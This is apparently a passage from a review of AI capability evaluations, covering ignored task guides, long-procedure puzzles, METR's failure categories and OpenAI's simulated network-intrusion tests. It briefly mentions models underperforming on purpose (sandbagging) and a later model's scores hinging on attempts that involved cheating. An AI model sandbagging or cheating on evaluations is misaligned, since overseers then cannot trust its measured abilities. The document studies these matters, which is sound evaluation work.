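### Help that the model does not follow

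A model can also receive correct help and fail to act on it. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving to Match Capabilities*, gave seven models 607 tasks, including engineering problems and document editing, with and without a human-written guide to each task. The guides slightly raised every model's average score across all the tasks. The researchers then selected 103 tasks on which the guides had helped stronger models clearly more than three weak ones. On these tasks, the guides raised GPT-5.6-luna's score by 31.1 points and lowered that of Gemma-4-E4B, the weakest model, by 8.8.

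In 86% of the runs that the weak models still failed, they broke a requirement stated in the guide. The tasks were chosen because the guide was useful to stronger models, so the share could be lower for guides in general.

A model can also break a stated requirement without ignoring it. If it can't calculate a required total, it will get the total wrong however closely it reads the instructions. The most common problem Yang and colleagues identified was that the model produced no output, for example because it stopped after one or two actions or treated a file format as if it were a tool. Such a run breaks almost any requirement about the finished work.

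To test whether the failures were partly due to how the guides were written, Yang and colleagues had a stronger model, Kimi-K3, rewrite the guides. Its instructions were based on the weak models' typical failures. For example, it had to give each requirement an action, a target and a way to tell when it is complete. The researchers discarded rewrites that gave away the answer. The new guides raised the weak models' scores by 5.1 to 14.1 points. Gemma-4-E4B gained the most, rising from 2.9 to 17.0 out of 100. When the weak models rewrote the guides themselves, their average score fell slightly.

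The original guides therefore suited the weak models poorly, although the rewrites may also have added useful content. Most of the shortfall remained, since the three models averaged only 38.7 out of 100 with Kimi-K3's guides.

Very general advice may not change what a model does, even when it addresses the right problem. In *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested six models in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores. One task is to put a heated mug on a side table. When the models are at the table with a cold mug, they often put it down instead of taking it to the microwave first.

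Liu and colleagues collected 116 situations of this kind and added a hint to "consider possible dependencies among task requirements". The hint changed success rates by between −2.8 and +5.2 percentage points. They then added a worked example, which explained that a mug must be heated before it goes on the table:

| Model | Original prompt | Hint and worked example |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, answering through fixed option labels | 41.7% | 58.3% |
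| Qwen3.8-27B, writing out its choice | 46.6% | 58.6% |
| GPT Decisions | 20.8% | 32.1% |
| JEV | 19.0% | 24.1% |
| Decider v1.2 | 89.7% | 85.3% |

The sixth model, GPT Luna, changed little. The drop for Decider amounts to about five of the 116 situations, so it could be chance.

The models failed even though they could identify the required step. When Liu and colleagues removed the placement from the goal and asked only for a heated mug, the probability that JEV assigned to actions towards the required change rose from 14.6% to 77.6%. All six models shifted in the same direction. The placement, which was the easier goal, had drawn them away from the step that had to come first, and a reminder was too weak to counter that. The general-purpose models in this experiment had to choose without reasoning first, so models that reason at length might make better use of the same hint.

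### Too many steps left to carry out

A model may know what to do and still make a mistake while doing it. A 2025 dispute over puzzles was mainly about whether this explains the failures of reasoning models. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested models that reason in writing before they answer, including DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg to hold disks temporarily. The player may move only one disk at a time and never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves.

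The models solved small versions of the Tower of Hanoi, but their accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. Shojaee and colleagues then put the solution algorithm in the prompt, so that the models only had to follow it. Accuracy did not improve, and it still collapsed at about the same number of disks. The result was similar for Checker Jumping, in which red and blue checkers on a line have to swap sides. The researchers took this as evidence that the models had a limited ability to follow logical steps.

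An algorithm is a plan, so it leaves all the moves to the model. It also adds little if the model already knows the method. Accuracy can then fall steeply just because the list of moves gets longer. By the p^t formula for a model that is equally reliable at every step, the chance of a perfect solution is:

| Disks | Moves | 99% reliable per move | 99.9% reliable per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
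| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

The model that is 99% reliable on each move would appear to lose the ability between five and eight disks, although its reliability per move does not change.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, argues that the failures came mostly from the test's design, partly because long answers run into output limits. At about 10 tokens per move, a 64,000-token answer has room for 12 disks but not 13. In a corrected version of the comment, Lawsen concedes that most models had collapsed before nine disks, well short of that limit. He suggests that the models chose to stop early, and cites one that wrote it would stop to avoid making its answer too long.

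Shojaee and colleagues replied in a later version of their paper that the errors came too early for this explanation. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255. They nevertheless removed the puzzles with more than 12 disks.

The objection about River Crossing, another of the puzzles, was clearly correct. Pairs of people have to cross a river in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, no solution exists, yet the original test counted every attempt at these versions as a failure. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) makes the same criticism. Shojaee and colleagues dropped these versions but pointed out that the models had mostly failed from three pairs upwards. The three-pair version can be solved in only 11 moves, so neither impossibility nor great length explains the failures there.

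Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and they did this with very high accuracy, though in only a few trials. The models evidently had access to the method, but they could have reproduced a program from memory, because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise. Writing the program also doesn't require carrying out the moves.

The Tower of Hanoi results therefore support the claim that these models could not reliably carry out a long procedure in writing, even when they had the method, but not the broader claim that they fail at reasoning in general. The length of the procedure was probably not the only cause, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet went wrong within 50 moves on a 12-disk puzzle but got past 100 moves on a 10-disk one, which a constant error rate would not predict.

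The running-total task of Sinha and colleagues separates execution from planning more cleanly, because the prompt supplies the facts as well as the plan. They calculate that a model with a constant success rate p per step has an even chance of completing about

H = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

steps without a mistake. At 99% reliability, H is about 69 steps, and at 99.9% it is about 693. A small improvement per step can therefore turn failure on a long task into success.

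Whether the model could reason in writing mattered just as much. DeepSeek-V3, which had to answer without doing so, could not reliably add more than six numbers in one turn. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning version of the same model, managed over 100. Other leading models of the time fell far short of GPT-5's 2,100 or more steps. Gemini 2.5 Pro could add up to 120 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude 4 Sonnet could add up to 432.

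The difficulty can also be concentrated in a few steps. In the Checker Jumping experiments in *LEAD*, the prompt contained the winning strategy and the current position, and the model had to give just the next move. Most moves caused almost no errors, but on a few, GPT-5.2 and the older o4-mini were wrong more than half the time. A majority vote over many answers often didn't help, because a model tended to repeat the same wrong move. Different models made errors at largely different positions, so the difficulty did not come only from the moves themselves.

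GPT-5.2 did much better when it could plan several moves together. With 13 to 17 checkers of each colour, it completed 0% to 36% of runs when it produced one move at a time, and 80% to 100% when it also planned eight moves ahead wherever its answers disagreed. So splitting a task into the smallest possible steps can make a model fail when larger steps would have let it find and correct its mistake.

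Newer models still have trouble as tasks get longer. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on nine kinds of puzzle and found that accuracy dropped sharply beyond certain puzzle sizes. *Openhagen Worlds* (2026) tested a more recent model on simulated scientific investigations. The model solved most of the short ones but only 8 of 14 with eight stages, while a scripted solver solved 13 of 14.

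On still longer investigations, of 12 to 20 stages, GPT-6.1 Sol used up its budget in all 32 of its failures. In 29 of them it left space in its notebook, and in the other three it filled the notebook only after the readings it needed had dropped out of its context. These were not guided tests, but they suggest a check to use in one. An evaluator could supply a correct record of the earlier results halfway through and see whether the model can then finish, before concluding that the remaining steps are too hard.

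### Failures mistaken for impossibility

In the robot experiments by Sun and colleagues, the model itself often declared a task impossible. In one attempt, the gripper closed on air near a drawer handle. The control software reported only that the gripper had closed, and the model concluded that the drawer was mechanically blocked. It then applied this conclusion to another task with that drawer.

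Sun and colleagues made two changes. They gave the model a fuller record of each failed attempt, including how far the hand stopped from its target, whether anything was between the gripper's jaws, and where each object ended up. They also added a lesson to the library only if the program behind it had worked in at least 8 of 15 practice trials.

Two tasks that the model had written off as physically impossible then went from 0% success to 45% and 98%:

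- In the first task, the model had to take a bowl out of a cabinet drawer, and had decided that the bowl could not be grasped. The new record showed that a surface had stopped the hand on its way down. The model approached from a clear direction and got the bowl.
- In the second, it had put a red bottle in a basket and blamed the failure on a physical limit of the placement. The record showed that the bottle had landed where intended. The model reread the instruction, realised that it had chosen the wrong object and put in the can instead.

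Both figures are averages of two runs. The 45% comes from a 90% success rate in one run and 0% in the other, so even the better record did not reliably lead to the right diagnosis.

Across 60 tasks, the average number per run with a false claim of impossibility fell from 19.5 to 8.5. Most of the improvement came from the fuller record, since the stricter library rule alone reduced the number only to 16. Sun and colleagues counted a claim as false if any version of their system reached 80% success on the task. They did not count the claims about pushing the plate and opening the bottom drawer as false, because the model never solved those tasks in the main runs. Yet with Claude's strategies, the same model had succeeded in 90% and 100% of trials on them.

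A repeated failure does not confirm the diagnosis either. Under the original rules, the model failed all 15 practice trials of putting a bottle of salad dressing in a basket and proposed the lesson that such a top-heavy bottle could not be placed there. A second copy of the model tried to follow the proposal, also failed, and approved the lesson. But in another run under the same rules, the model placed the same bottle in the basket in 88% of trials.

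The fuller record could also mislead the model by leaving out relevant details. One program turned off a stove in 12 of 15 practice trials, but the record did not include the angle of the knob. For the three failed trials, the record showed only that the stove had not moved, and the model concluded that the rotation was impossible.

Qwen never completed a nut-assembly task, with or without the new method, and still called it physically infeasible. Claude Opus 5.5 completed the task in every trial, so it was possible. Investigating whether it was beyond Qwen would require testing Qwen with Claude's strategy for that task.

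### Sorting failures by cause

An evaluator needs some way to decide which failures to take at face value. In guidelines from 2024, METR, a nonprofit that studies whether AI systems could pose catastrophic risks, divides failures into three categories:

| Category | Meaning | Examples | What the evaluator should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | An easily fixable problem unrelated to underlying ability | A bug cuts off the instructions; the model refuses on ethical grounds; it submits an unchecked answer with plenty of budget left | Fix the problem and rerun the task, patch over it and continue, or count the run as a success |
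| Real | A limitation with no obvious fix | The model misunderstands a difficult technical concept or struggles to use earlier information | Try to fix it on practice tasks, but let failures on the final test stand |
| Trade-off | A problem with an easy fix here that might cause trouble on other tasks | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of budget; it uses one tool too often | Treat it as spurious, or fix it on practice tasks and let any remaining failures stand |

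Failures caused by faults in the test itself are always spurious. Such faults include wrong automatic scoring, missing files, crashes, and ambiguous instructions that the model interprets reasonably but not as the scorer expects. METR suggests that a spurious failure in the model's behaviour should be obvious to an attentive person without specialist knowledge and should recur in the same way, as when a model repeatedly assumes that a human will finish the work.

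The puzzle dispute shows that how a failure is classified can depend heavily on the rules of the test. Failures on the unsolvable river crossings were spurious because the tasks had bugs, and stopping early with budget left would also be spurious. A wrong move midway through a long Tower of Hanoi solution is harder to classify. METR lists difficulty with mental logic as a real failure when the logic is unavoidable, but as a trade-off when the model could have written code instead. The same mistake would therefore count differently depending on whether the model was allowed to run programs.

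METR's scheme also treats hints differently than Scaffolded Task Design does. If a model fails because it lacks a generally useful fact, such as today's date, METR counts the failure as spurious, and the evaluator can add the fact to every prompt. If the model lacks a hint that applies only to one task, METR counts the failure as real, whereas Scaffolded Task Design would call the task learnable if the hint led to success. The two differ because METR wants to estimate what a model could do with moderate further development and no one to supply the missing step.

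METR describes its categories as informed guesses and had not tested whether failures divide up this way or respond to fixes as expected. "Real" means only that a failure has no obvious remedy, and METR includes failures that better agent software might overcome.

METR applied the classification to the reasoning version of GPT-5. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), METR found at least seven tasks that the model never completed and was confident that these failures reflected real limits on its abilities. This is better evidence than a raw score because METR examined why the attempts failed, but it applies only to that model with the software and number of attempts METR used. A model could also underperform deliberately, and METR acknowledged that its tests lacked rigorous countermeasures against this.

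Scoring rules can affect results even more than how individual failures are classified. METR summarises a model's ability as a time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5's time horizon was about two and a quarter hours. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports that the estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, a later model, was 11.3 hours if METR counted attempts that involved cheating as failures, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. The higher estimate is beyond the range where METR considers its test reliable.

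## Why is a failure at the last step hard to interpret?

An evaluator can supply any step of a problem except the last, because the result of the last step is the answer. The model therefore has to do the last step itself in every version of the problem, and if it can't, it will fail them all. Scaffolded Task Design (STaD) then labels the problem intractable for that model, however well the model handles the other steps.

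In the problem about Josh's house, the label depends on which step a model gets wrong. Suppose two models can each do three of the four steps. The first always goes wrong when it adds the price and the repairs. It fails the original problem but succeeds when the question states that Josh spent $130,000, so the problem counts as learnable. The second always goes wrong at the last step, when it subtracts the spending from the new value. No variant removes that subtraction, so the problem counts as intractable.

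A model will seldom fail every version through bad luck alone. If it got the last step of a five-step problem right half the time, independently on each version, it would fail the original and all four variants only about 3% of the time (0.5^5). A model that fails every version probably has a recurring difficulty, but the cause could be anything the versions share, including the required answer format.

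An and colleagues partly acknowledge this, noting that their help stops before the final step, so a failure may reflect difficulty in combining the intermediate results or in completing that step. They add that a model may have misunderstood the original question or been unable to plan how to divide it up. Planning seems the least likely cause when only one step remains, since the supplied steps already contain most of the plan. An and colleagues nevertheless conclude that intractable tasks demand higher-level reasoning to integrate several components. Their results don't establish this, because a weakness in one simple step would also lead to a task being labelled intractable.

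### An answer already in the prompt

The problem about Brandon and Levi's meetings ends with a formatting step. Brandon is free from 11:00 to 12:30 and from 2:30 to 4:30, and Levi from 9:00 to 11:30 and from 4:30 to 5:00. The teacher model divides the problem into four steps:

1. Find when both are free. This is only 11:00 to 11:30, since Brandon's second free period ends just as Levi's begins.
2. Find the half-hour meetings that fit, starting on the hour or half hour. There is one, at 11:00.
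3. Count them. The count is 1.
4. Write the answer as JSON.

When three steps are supplied, only the formatting remains, so a failure there isn't evidence that the model reasons poorly about time. The other variants don't show whether it does, since they end with the same formatting step.

A model could fail at the last step by giving an empty answer or none at all, which the judge model must reject, or by working through the schedules again and arriving at a different number. Formatting shouldn't cause a failure, because the judge is told to ignore formatting differences, so a plain "1" should count as correct. An and colleagues don't break the failures down by cause.

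The last step sometimes requires real mathematics. One Math-Hard problem asks for the smallest real number x at which the square root of (x − 3)² − (x − 8)² is defined. The first three steps reduce the expression under the root to 5(2x − 11), which must not be negative. The last step is to solve that inequality for the smallest x, 5.5. A failure here would suggest trouble with a simple inequality, but it wouldn't show whether the model could have done the factoring. An evaluator therefore needs to check what the last step was before drawing a conclusion from the label.

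### Formatting skill and intractable rates

If formatting caused most of the intractable results, models that are worse at formatting should have more of them. An and colleagues don't make this comparison, but it can be made from their figures for three groups of problems that all end with a JSON step. One group involves converting units and calculating with durations, another involves adding times that cross midnight, and the third involves overlapping schedules. The table lists the models in order of accuracy on separate JSON questions.

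| Model | JSON accuracy | Unit-conversion accuracy | Intractable: unit conversion (61 problems) | Intractable: crossing midnight (41) | Intractable: overlapping schedules (65) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70% | 70% | 0% | 0% | 4.6% |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 66% | 60% | 0% | 4.9% | 7.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 55% | 51% | 1.6% | 4.9% | 23.1% |
| Granite-3.3-2B | 53% | 37% | 31.1% | 29.3% | 24.6% |
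| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | 42% | 27.9% | 19.5% | 7.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 38% | 33% | 59.0% | 31.7% | 21.5% |

On the unit-conversion problems, models with lower JSON accuracy have higher intractable rates, with only Granite-3.3-2B and Llama-3.1-8B out of order. But the intractable rate also rises as accuracy on separate unit-conversion questions falls, with no model out of order. The figures therefore don't show whether the models are weak at formatting or more generally weak on this kind of problem.

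The overlapping-schedules problems are evidence against formatting as the main cause. Llama-3.1-8B has the second-lowest JSON accuracy but the same intractable rate as Granite-3.3-8B. Model size fits the rates on these problems better, since the three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters have rates of 5% to 8% and the three smaller ones have rates of 22% to 25%. Qwen2.5-3B's rate also rises from under 2% on unit conversion to 23% on schedules, although both groups end with a JSON step, so something other than formatting skill must contribute to the difference. Models may sometimes redo the calculation instead of using the supplied result, and make more mistakes with schedules than with units.

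All of this is only suggestive because it rests on six models. The JSON scores may also measure more than formatting. In the example that An and colleagues gave the teacher, the correct result of the formatting step includes the worked explanation and the final value, so a model could write valid JSON and still be marked wrong because the value is wrong.

### When a required format lowers accuracy

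*Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) measured the effect of a required format more directly, by giving four models 100 competition mathematics problems. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 88.7% when it could reason freely, but only 52.5% when it had to write its reasoning and answer in a detailed JSON template. With equally detailed instructions but no required format, it solved 80.7%, so most of the loss came from the format. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% with or without the template. On easier school problems, JSON changed no model's score by more than four points.

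Fan proposes that formatting and reasoning compete for a model's limited capacity, and that this matters only when the problem is already near the model's limit. But part of the effect occurred simply because Haiku often ran out of space before finishing its answer. GPT-4o-mini still lost 28 points with ample space.

In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) found smaller losses. They tested six open-weight models on mathematics, science and logic problems in four formats. When the prompt requested a format but the software did not enforce it, the models lost between 0.9 and 6.6 percentage points on average. They also tested Claude Haiku 4.5, which gained about one point on mathematics with JSON. The harder problems and cut-off answers in Fan's study could explain why the same model did so much worse there.

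If Fan is right about capacity, the format should do little harm when the model only has to copy a number, as in the last variant of the meeting problem. It should do more harm when the last step is hard or when the model reworks the whole problem. STaD's format is also less demanding than Fan's template. It has two fields, with the explanation first, so the model can reason before it answers.

Both papers found that a model loses much less accuracy if it answers freely and formats the result afterwards. In a separate run of Fan's experiment, this raised Haiku's accuracy from 54% to 82%, compared with 89% for free reasoning alone. An evaluator can use the same method to check whether a last-step failure comes from the required format.

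Marking errors can also make a correct answer look like a failure. Lee and colleagues found that their automatic marking missed correct mathematical answers inside format markup, which made the formats look more harmful than they were. They replaced it with a judge model that compared the mathematical value.

### Facts that a model knows but can't combine

The last step may instead require the model to combine several supplied results, and models can fail at this even when they have every result. *Composition Collapse* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested this with historical dates. In one question, the model must put four events in order: the discovery of penicillin, the moon landing, the invention of the telephone and the end of the First World War. The paper counted a question only if the model could answer consistently about each fact in several wordings and could also answer each sub-question.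 Of the questions that met this condition, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct failed 12% of those with two facts and 70% of those with four.

In a follow-up, they used 165 problems about invented families, places and numbers, and put all the necessary facts in the prompt. The model answered every sub-question correctly for 36 of these problems. It still got the main question wrong in 28 of the 36 (78%), going by the counts for each kind of problem, although the paper gives the overall rate as 89%. The model already had every fact it needed, so supplying more would not have helped.

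Three further results show how little such a failure reveals about what a model could do under other conditions:

- Yu and colleagues examined 251 failures by several models and found that 70 came from scoring or format problems. The reasoning in those answers was largely correct.
- The models normally had to answer after at most four sentences of reasoning. When Qwen3-8B could reason at length, it solved 23 of 32 questions that it had failed.
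- Reinforcement learning on questions with two and four facts cut Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's failure rate at four facts from 70% to 25%, while its knowledge of the separate facts hardly changed. Its failure rate at eight facts fell only from 81% to 74%. In a longer run that included questions with eight facts, that rate fell to 36%.

The training results are the clearest evidence that a failure to combine known facts need not be permanent. They also show that training on short combinations may help little with longer ones.

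Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) studied a different difficulty that people also call a failure to combine facts in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*. For example, they asked models for the birth year of a book's author, and separately for the author's name and for that author's birth year. GPT-4o got the combined question wrong in 49% of the cases where it answered both parts correctly. The figure was 39% for the largest Llama 3 model and 18% for o4-mini, which could reason before answering. These problems would normally count as learnable in a guided test, because the model gives the right year once it has the author's name. But in the follow-up by Yu and colleagues, the model failed even though it already had the facts.

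Supplying the answer doesn't always help as much as one would expect, either. In *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?*, Meng, Mohammed and Monz (2026) asked questions that required two documents, often in different languages. One asks which government position was held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in *Kiss and Tell*. The first document identifies her as Shirley Temple, and the second gives her position as chief of protocol. For up to 18% of the questions it got wrong, Gemma-3-27B had answered both sub-questions correctly when asked them separately.

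Meng and colleagues then gave the model the two sub-questions with its own answers and asked the full question again. The second of those answers was also the answer to the full question, so the model only had to repeat it. On the cases where the model had failed to combine the two answers, its score, measured by word overlap with the reference answer, rose from 7% to 40%, which is still far below full marks. Marking may explain part of the shortfall, because a partial answer or one in the wrong language also scores poorly.

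The experiment also gives a reason to try more than one set of steps. In up to 33% of the cases where the model answered the full question correctly, it failed the first sub-question. A model may reach an answer by a different route from the one the evaluator has in mind, so steps based on the evaluator's route may not suit it.

The term "composition failure" can cover several problems. *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026) reports that 58.6% of errors on scientific questions were composition failures, even though the full reasoning path was in the prompt. But the definition includes both answers that name the wrong entity and answers too vague to name the required one. An evaluator would need to read the responses to tell a reasoning failure from a lack of precision.

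### A last step that is a large task

The last step of a mathematics problem is often a single calculation, but in other tasks it can be most of the work. *Representation Alignment as a Bottleneck in LLM-Based Retrosynthesis Planning* (Yoo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on planning how to make a molecule from simpler ones. The models had to turn chemical structures written as text into a description in a formal planning language, which a separate planning program then used to search for a sequence of reactions.

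None of the seven models succeeded when they had to do everything in one answer. When Yoo and colleagues supplied the intermediate information in organised form, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3.1 wrote descriptions that let the program solve every problem. The other four models still produced no usable plans. In STaD's terms, the task would be learnable for three models and intractable for four.

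A pass-or-fail result at the last step can make two models with similar skills look completely different. The step required a long and exact description of many reactions, so a few omissions could make a plan impossible. Gemini 3.1 solved every problem and Gemini 2.5 Flash solved none, yet their average accuracy in describing the reactions was almost the same, at 84.0% and 83.5%, and both described the starting materials and goals perfectly. The accuracies are averaged over sets of different sizes, so they may hide a larger gap on particular problems.

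GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2 also solved every problem when they worked in stages from their own intermediate results. They therefore didn't need correct results from the researchers to do each stage, and they failed every problem in a single answer because they had to do all the stages at once. Yoo and colleagues don't report splitting the final description step into smaller stages in this way, which might have helped the four models that failed.

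### Choosing the last step of an everyday task

*STEPBENCH* (Rahmani, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested last steps directly, using 6,885 sets of instructions from the website wikiHow. The model gets the goal and every step except the last, then chooses the last step from four options. For example, the instructions for making cake flour from all-purpose flour are to measure a cup of flour, remove two tablespoons, replace them with cornstarch and sift the mixture five times. The model would get the first three steps and have to pick the sifting. The wrong options come from other wikiHow instructions, and one closely resembles the correct step.

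The researchers also asked each model to write a complete plan from the goal alone. A judge model checked whether the plan contained an error serious enough to prevent success. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Chose the correct last step | Wrote a valid full plan |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78.8% | 84.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75.7% | 92.1% |
| Qwen3 32B | 62.7% | 73.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 28.2% | 55.0% |
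| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.6% | 53.6% |
| Random guessing | 25.0% | – |

Across the 14 model configurations, those that were better at choosing the last step generally wrote valid plans more often (rank correlation 0.95). But Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B chose the last step about as well as random guessing and still wrote valid plans more than half the time. An evaluator who saw only their last-step scores might wrongly conclude that they couldn't complete everyday procedures.

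Several features of the test may contribute to this gap. A model that writes its own plan can end it differently from the original, whereas the multiple-choice test accepts only the original ending. Small models may also have trouble with the multiple-choice format. The reference steps are imperfect, since a majority of human reviewers approved only 81.5% of 200 sampled procedures. The judge of full plans agreed with the human majority 82.5% of the time, so the plan scores are also approximate.

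Last steps weren't unusually hard to choose. When the researchers removed a step from a random position instead of the last step, 12 of the 14 configurations did worse. This suggests that last-step failures are hard to interpret because a guided test can't supply the last step, not because last steps are especially difficult.

### Follow-up tests

An evaluator can investigate an intractable result by starting from the variant with every step but the last supplied and changing one thing at a time:

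| Possible cause | Follow-up test | Expected result if this is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| The model can't return a result in the required form, or the marking is faulty | Copy test: state the final answer and ask for it in the required format | The model fails, or the judge rejects a correct answer |
| The format interferes with the reasoning | Ask for a plain answer first and format it afterwards | The plain answer is correct |
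| The model can't do the last step | Ask the last step alone as a short question | The model fails this but passes the copy test |
| The model can't use the supplied results within the full problem | Ask the last step alone as a short question | The model succeeds here but still fails the full variant, even with a plain answer |
| The rewritten question is confusing | Restate it, for example as the original question followed by a list of results | The model succeeds with the new wording |
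| The model succeeds only occasionally | Sample many answers to the same variant | Some of the answers are correct |
| The steps are unsuitable or too large | Use another decomposition, or divide the last step further | The model succeeds with the new steps |

For the house problem, the copy test would state that Josh made a profit of $70,000 and ask for the profit. A test of the last step alone would ask for $200,000 minus $130,000. For the meeting problem, the variant with three solved steps is already a copy test because it contains the answer. If a model fails that variant, its output and the marking need checking before anyone investigates its reasoning.

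Trying a different decomposition is most useful when the last step contains more than one operation. In the inequality problem, for example, an evaluator could first supply the solution, x ≥ 5.5, and ask only for the smallest value. An and colleagues repeated their analysis with a second teacher, but they compared bottlenecks, which by definition come from problems that a model solved with help. So the comparison doesn't show whether intractable problems stayed intractable when the steps changed.

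Each follow-up also gives the model another chance, so the evaluator should compare the follow-up's success rate with the rate on the unchanged variant over the same number of attempts.

These tests examine only the last step and how the model uses the supplied results. To learn whether the model can do the earlier steps, an evaluator can ask for an intermediate result instead of the final answer. In the house problem, that could be the new value of the house instead of the profit. A model that answers $200,000 without help can do the second and third steps together, even if STaD labels the full problem intractable. The new value doesn't depend on the first step, which gives Josh's total spending, so the evaluator would need to ask for that separately.

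## How have safety evaluators used guided tests, and how well did the results hold up?

AI developers test their models before release for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks. How much help a model needs can matter as much as whether it succeeds. A model that can carry out an attack only after an expert has written most of the program adds little to what that expert could already do. A model that needs only a rough plan could help less skilled attackers, and one that needs only a goal could run many attacks without supervision.

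OpenAI makes a similar distinction in its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide which models need extra safeguards. A model has "High" cybersecurity capability if it removes bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches the next level, "Critical", if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems "without human intervention", or plan and carry out new kinds of attack given only a general goal.

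Evaluators also hope guided tests will give early warning. An unaided score stays at zero until the first success, but a model that needs less help than its predecessors may be getting close to succeeding without it. OpenAI's results on one simulated network, published over a year, allow a limited check of this idea.

### The Online Retailer scenario

In April 2025, OpenAI introduced a test called Cyber Range in the system card for its o3 and o4-mini models. A system card is a report on a model's abilities and safety that the developer publishes at release. In each scenario, the model starts with access to one computer in a simulated network and has to reach a goal elsewhere in that network.

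The Online Retailer scenario imitates the network of a small web shop, and the goal is to obtain sensitive data. OpenAI noted that none of the steps was new and that models should have some success with each one individually. The scenario was hard because the model had to find the weaknesses itself, work with real software and act in the right order.

OpenAI tested three levels of help:

- Unaided, the model received only the goal and the key for logging in to the first computer.
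- With hints, it also received a rough plan.
- With solver code, it received part of a program that solves the scenario.

Each model had 30 trials at each level. No model solved the scenario unaided or with the plan, but o3 and o4-mini solved it fairly reliably with the code. The comparison understates how much the code helped, because OpenAI's main score with the code counted success on a single attempt, while at the other two levels it counted success at least once in 12 attempts.

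OpenAI also recorded which intermediate milestones the models reached. Without help, they did not get very far. With the plan, o3 and o4-mini got much further but became stuck at one step, and the code got them past it. The plan named the relevant parts of the network and their rough order, so part of the models' difficulty was working out where to go in the network. OpenAI warns that the milestones are only a rough measure of progress because they omit some necessary steps that were hard to detect automatically.

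Older models did badly even with the code and did not always read it properly, so their failures are weak evidence of whether they could have carried out the steps. In an easier scenario, Simple Privilege Escalation, o4-mini working unaided reached every milestone that OpenAI tracked but did not manage the final action, a kind of failure that is hard to interpret.

OpenAI concluded that o3 and o4-mini did not pose a high risk of autonomous cyber operations, because neither could solve either scenario without the code. It also predicted that later models would do better and said it had begun building harder tests.

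### From a rough plan to no help

By August 2025, a model could solve the Online Retailer scenario with less help. In the system card for GPT-5, OpenAI reports that GPT-5-thinking-mini was the first model to solve it when given the plan. The larger GPT-5-thinking still failed even with the plan. OpenAI had dropped the condition that supplied solver code because it made the task too easy.

The smaller model's success suggests that larger models don't always need less help. OpenAI says the likely reason is that GPT-5-thinking usually made shorter attempts than the mini version. The difference may therefore be due more to how long each model kept trying than to how much it knew about security.

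The first apparently unaided pass came three months later. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), published on 18 November, reports that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max passed Online Retailer and that three other models, including GPT-5, failed. A pass now meant at least one success in 16 trials. The August models had 30 trials and never succeeded unaided, so the new result did not come from allowing more attempts.

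| Date of system card | Unaided | With a rough plan | With partial code |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | No model | No model | o3 and o4-mini |
| August 2025 | No model | GPT-5-thinking-mini, but not GPT-5-thinking | Dropped as too easy |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (probably unaided) | Not reported | Not reported |
| December 2025 to April 2026 | Every later model listed (probably unaided) | Not reported | Not reported |

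OpenAI does not state in the November card whether the models had hints. It lists GPT-5 as failing two easier scenarios that GPT-5-thinking had solved in August with a plan. This suggests that the November runs had no plan, but the August successes were infrequent, so GPT-5 might have failed all 16 November trials even with a plan.

OpenAI's February 2026 system card for GPT-5.3-Codex gives a stronger clue about how it scored guided successes. A new scenario, Binary Exploitation, requires the model to find and analyse a modified program. In side experiments, earlier models had solved it only when OpenAI supplied exact technical details. The results table marks those models as failing, so successes with that kind of help did not count. The same table lists GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as passing the Online Retailer scenario.

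OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 Thinking and the three later models it covers passed Online Retailer. In April, GPT-5.5 also passed. This run of passes is unlikely to be luck. If each of the six models from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max onwards succeeded in only 1 in 30 trials on average, the chance of all six passing would be about half a percent.

### More working memory in place of a plan

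The models may have needed less help because they could work on longer tasks, rather than because they had become better at the individual steps. OpenAI names GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's ability to work on long tasks as one of the main causes of its improvement in cybersecurity. Exploring a network produces long logs that quickly fill a model's context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could condense its work and continue in a fresh window, and OpenAI let it use up to ten windows.

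This suggests that the plan had helped by saving space in the model's context window. A model told which parts of a network matter has less to explore, so it uses less context. With more context available, it can find those parts without the plan. OpenAI did not test this explanation directly, which would have required running GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with and without the extra context windows, and with and without the plan.

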